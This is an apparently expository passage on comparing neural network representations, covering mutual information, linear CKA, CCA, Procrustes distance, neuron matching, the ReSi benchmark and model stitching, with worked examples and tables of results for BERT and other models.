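Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. It is almost useless for testing whether two layers hold the same information, because a transformer without added randomness always computes the same activations from the same text.

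If 1,024 sentences are equally likely and no two have exactly the same activations in a layer, the activations identify the sentence, so the layer has $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits of information about which sentence the model received. The same is true of every other layer that keeps the sentences distinct, even in an untrained model. Any two such layers also share 10 bits of information.

Labels have the same problem. In the negation example, the copy without the tenth neuron still has a full bit of information about negation on these sentences if the other nine neurons identify each sentence, because one could then look up the sentence's label. But that lookup table wouldn't help with a new sentence.

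For continuous activations and unlimited inputs, mutual information is often infinite. Researchers can make it finite by adding noise or sorting activations into bins, but the result then depends largely on the amount of noise. The tenth neuron in the original layer carries almost one bit of information about negation when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, but about 0.007 bits when the standard deviation is 1. The model itself adds no such noise, so it provides no basis for choosing between these figures. A more useful question is how much information a limited decoder, such as a linear probe, can extract from a layer.

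### CKA as agreement between linear read-outs

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that linear CKA has an exact meaning in terms of linear readers. Choose a target $z$, a list with one number per input. For layer $X$, find the weights $w$ that maximise

$$\frac1n\,z\cdot Xw-\frac b2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards a read-out $Xw$ that lines up with the target, and the second penalises large weights. The best weights are $w=X^\top z/(nb)$, which gives the read-out

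$$Xw=\frac{1}{nb}\,XX^\top z$$

The Gram matrix thus turns a target into the layer's read-out of it. Do the same for layer $Y$ and take the dot product of the two read-outs. If the target's entries are random, uncorrelated with each other and of variance 1, the average of $z_iz_j$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The average dot product is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n^2b^2}\,\langle XX^\top,YY^\top\rangle$$

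which is CKA's numerator apart from a constant. Dividing by the same average for each layer with itself, under a square root, gives CKA. A high score therefore means that, over many random targets, the read-outs from the two layers tend to agree.

CCA fits the same scheme but penalises the size of the read-out instead of the size of the weights. For layers of equal width, the result is the average squared CCA correlation. Ridge regression, which penalises the weights while fitting the target, lies between the two. As its penalty grows, its read-outs approach those of CKA, up to a common factor. CKA therefore compares very heavily penalised regressions, in which low-variance directions hardly contribute. In the negation example, the tenth neuron has a hundredth of the variance of the others, so its part of any target, relative to the other neurons' parts, is a hundredth of what it would be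 under CCA.

Xiong and colleagues point out that their centred kernel distance has a similar interpretation, as an average difference between read-outs.

### What the read-out result assumes

The result is exact, but its targets are unlike most properties that researchers care about. Uncorrelated entries mean that two paraphrases of the same sentence get unrelated target values, whereas their topic or sentiment would normally be the same. Harvey and colleagues also give a version for correlated targets, in which a table of the correlations goes between the two Gram matrices:

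$$\mathbb E[\text{agreement}]=\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_zK_Y)$$

Here $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are the Gram matrices divided by $nb$, and $K_z$ is the average of $zz^\top$. The agreement between the ten-neuron layer and its damaged copy is almost perfect when averaged over uncorrelated targets, but it is 0 when negation is the only target. So CKA is a poor guide to any one property, even though it describes the average exactly.

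Two layers could give nearly the same read-out of a target and both be badly wrong, so agreement doesn't imply accuracy. The result concerns regression with centred activations and a quadratic penalty on the weights, and Harvey and colleagues leave linear classifiers to later work. The read-outs are also fitted and compared on the same fixed set of inputs, so the result doesn't guarantee that they will agree on new text.

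### Deleting directions from BERT

Ding and colleagues tested whether measures detect a loss of readable information. They deleted the principal directions of the last layer of a BERT model, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a linear probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a change as detectable once the layer's distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between layers of models trained from different random seeds.

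The comparison included the Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains after rotating one layer as close as possible to the other. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Directions deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
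| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The formula for CKA in terms of principal directions explains why it reacts so late. Between a layer and a copy that keeps only some of its directions,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along direction $i$. Suppose a layer has 768 directions and the variance of direction $i$ is proportional to $1/i$. Keeping only the top 23 directions, or 3%, discards almost half the variance, but CKA is still 0.99. The corresponding Procrustes similarity is the square root of the share of variance kept, without the squares inside the sums, and it falls to 0.72.

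The drop from 80% to 63% shows that the small directions CKA ignores in this layer contain information about sentiment, not only noise.

### Which measures follow changes in accuracy

Ding and colleagues then ran broader tests on language and image models. Each test compared layers or models that differed in a known way, such as depth or random seed. They took the most accurate one as the reference and calculated how far each of the others was from it, both in accuracy and by each similarity measure. The table gives the rank correlation between these two distances, where 1 is perfect agreement.

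| What varied | Accuracy on | Linear CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT layer and seed | QNLI probe | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| BERT layer and seed | SST-2 probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted directions and seed | SST-2 probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonym test | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | number test | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
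| Image network layer and seed | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.51 | 0.49 | – |
| Image network layer and seed | SVHN probe | 0.37 | 0.36 | – |
| Image network seed | corrupted images | 0.04 | 0.06 | – |

PWCCA has no scores for the image networks because those networks had more neurons than inputs. CKA did best when the layers came from different depths. The Procrustes distance always scored close to the best measure, which is a good reason to report it alongside CKA.

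HANS contains sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. The 100 fine-tuned models in this test differed greatly on it, with accuracies from 0 to nearly 60%. More surprisingly, the distances between models partly predicted these differences, even though Ding and colleagues recorded the activations only on ordinary sentence pairs. A measure that ignores all variation between random seeds would therefore miss some differences that matter for behaviour.

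When the pretraining seed also varied, no measure was very useful, with correlations of at most 0.24 on the antonym and number tests. High similarity on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that two models will behave alike on unusual text.

Ding and colleagues did not test any measure that matches single neurons.

### CKA and neuron matching in the ReSi benchmark

The 24 measures in the *ReSi* benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues include one that matches neurons one-to-one and another, closer to maximum neuron correlation, that lets several neurons share a partner. Linear CKA's first place on language models, mentioned earlier, is based on the combined results of six tests.

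Two of them compare similarity with differences in accuracy and in output probabilities. In three others, the researchers trained groups of models on data with different amounts of random labels, misleading shortcuts, or altered inputs. A measure does well if it gives higher similarity scores to models from the same group than to models from different groups. The sixth is the test of layer distance described earlier.

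The table gives examples for one model of each kind, using the shared-partner version of neuron matching. Scores in the first two rows and the last row are rank correlations, and the others are areas under the precision–recall curve. A perfect score is 1 in every row.

| Test | BERT: CKA | BERT: neurons | ResNet18: CKA | ResNet18: neurons | GraphSAGE: CKA | GraphSAGE: neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
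| Accuracy difference | −0.06 | −0.33 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Output difference | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered inputs | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Layer distance | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

CKA beats neuron matching in all six BERT tests, but it does poorly on some of them. Its correlation with differences in accuracy is about zero. The shortcut test used three groups of five models, so about 29% of pairs came from the same group and a random measure would score about 0.29. CKA scored 0.38, which is only a little better. Ranking first among 24 measures therefore doesn't make CKA a reliable test of whether two language models rely on the same features.

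On SmolLM2-1.7B, the only GPT-style model in the benchmark, the better measure depended on the task. When the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, neuron matching had a correlation of 0.61 with output differences, while CKA had 0.08. On film reviews, CKA had the higher correlation, at 0.52 compared with 0.37 for neuron matching.

Maximum neuron correlation probably did well on SmolLM2 because Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned all copies from the same pretrained model, so each neuron started out identical in every copy. The BERT copies came from different pretraining seeds, so their neurons had no common starting point. If this explanation is right, maximum neuron correlation is more useful for comparing fine-tuned versions of one model than for comparing separately trained models. All these tests except the one on layer distance used only the final hidden layer, so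 they provide little evidence about the middle layers of a network.

### When a linear match implies a neuron match

Under some conditions, networks that match up to a linear map must also match neuron by neuron. *Contravariance Theory* calls two layers weakly equivalent if a linear map plus a constant turns one layer's activations into the other's without losing any distinctions. It calls them strongly equivalent if their individual neurons match, apart from scaling.

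The main theorem concerns two networks that are weakly equivalent at two adjacent layers. If they solve a task to a given standard, the share of matched neurons in the lower layer is at least

$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the layer's width and $m$ is the smallest number of neurons whose nonlinearity any network of that architecture must use there to solve the task equally well. A task that needs every neuron therefore forces a complete match.

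The proof relies on where each neuron's nonlinearity bends. A ReLU, for example, outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so it bends at 0. If a neuron in the second network were a mixture of several neurons in the first, it would bend on different inputs than they do, and no linear map at the next layer could remove the difference.

For matched neurons, the correlation before the nonlinearity is 1 or −1. But neither kind of equivalence guarantees a high CKA, because both allow rescaling. Suppose a ReLU layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and we multiply the inputs to half of them by 10 and divide their outgoing weights by 10. The network still computes the same function, and maximum neuron correlation before the nonlinearity is still 1, but CKA between the old and new layers is 0.71.

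The theorem covers plain networks with ReLU or a smooth variant, without a transformer's attention and skip connections. It also assumes an exact linear match, although the paper includes an approximate version. Gurnee and colleagues' finding that few MLP neurons match across GPT-2 seeds is consistent with the theorem. Those models may not be linearly equivalent, or the task may require only a small share of their neurons, in which case $m/d$ is small and the theorem guarantees little.

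### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one model's later layers can use the activations from another model's layer. A researcher runs model A up to a chosen layer, passes the activations through a linear map, and feeds the result into the later layers of model B. The researcher trains only the map. If the combined model is about as accurate as B, then A's layer contains the information B's later layers need for the task, and a linear map can convert it into a form they can use.

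Stitching handles both kinds of error described at the start of this section. The map can undo a stretch, so the rescaled ReLU layer would stitch perfectly despite its CKA of 0.71. It cannot restore the missing negation neuron, so the damaged copy would fail on questions about negation despite a CKA above 0.99999. In the earlier experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues inserted a map into a single network in much the same way.

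Stitching results depend on direction, as maximum neuron correlation does. A linear map can turn the eight position neurons of layer B into the single neuron of layer A, but no linear map can do the reverse. Stitching in only one direction would miss this difference. Stitching is also harder between language models with different tokenisers, because the activations have to line up with positions that the second model can process.

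Stitching can also succeed too easily. If A's layer already separates the right answers from the wrong ones, a map trained on the answers could turn that distinction into activations that make B give the right output, even if B never produces such activations on real text. Training the map to reproduce B's own activations makes this less likely, but a least-squares fit gives most weight to high-variance directions and might drop a low-variance direction that B needs.

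Even a fair success concerns only B's later layers. It does not establish that A's own later layers use the same information.

### Sentences that the evidence supports

Testing whether a model uses the information in a layer requires changing part of the model and measuring the effect on its output. Bau and colleagues did this by erasing neurons, and Wu and colleagues by freezing layers. CKA cannot replace these tests, because Davari and colleagues drastically changed networks' CKA scores with almost no effect on accuracy.

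The table gives examples of claims that each result would justify. The examples assume that high scores are well above their chance baselines, that low scores are well below 1, and that a few outliers do not determine the score.

| Result | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| High linear CKA | "On these passages, the two layers have a similar overall arrangement, mostly along their high-variance directions." | "The second layer has kept all the information in the first." |
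| Low linear CKA | "The layers arrange these passages differently." | "The layers hold different information." |
| High maximum neuron correlation from A to B | "Most neurons in A have a close counterpart in B on these passages." | "Each of these neurons stands for one concept." |
| Low maximum neuron correlation from A to B | "Few neurons in A have a close counterpart in B." | "The two models have learned different things." |
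| High CCA or regression score on new passages | "Linear combinations of one layer's neurons predict much of the other layer." | "A classifier would need equally few examples to learn from either layer." |
| Equal probe accuracy for negation | "A linear classifier can detect negation equally well in both layers." | "Both models use negation when they predict the next word." |
| Successful stitching from A to B | "B's later layers can do this task with A's layer after a linear map." | "A and B solve the task in the same way." |
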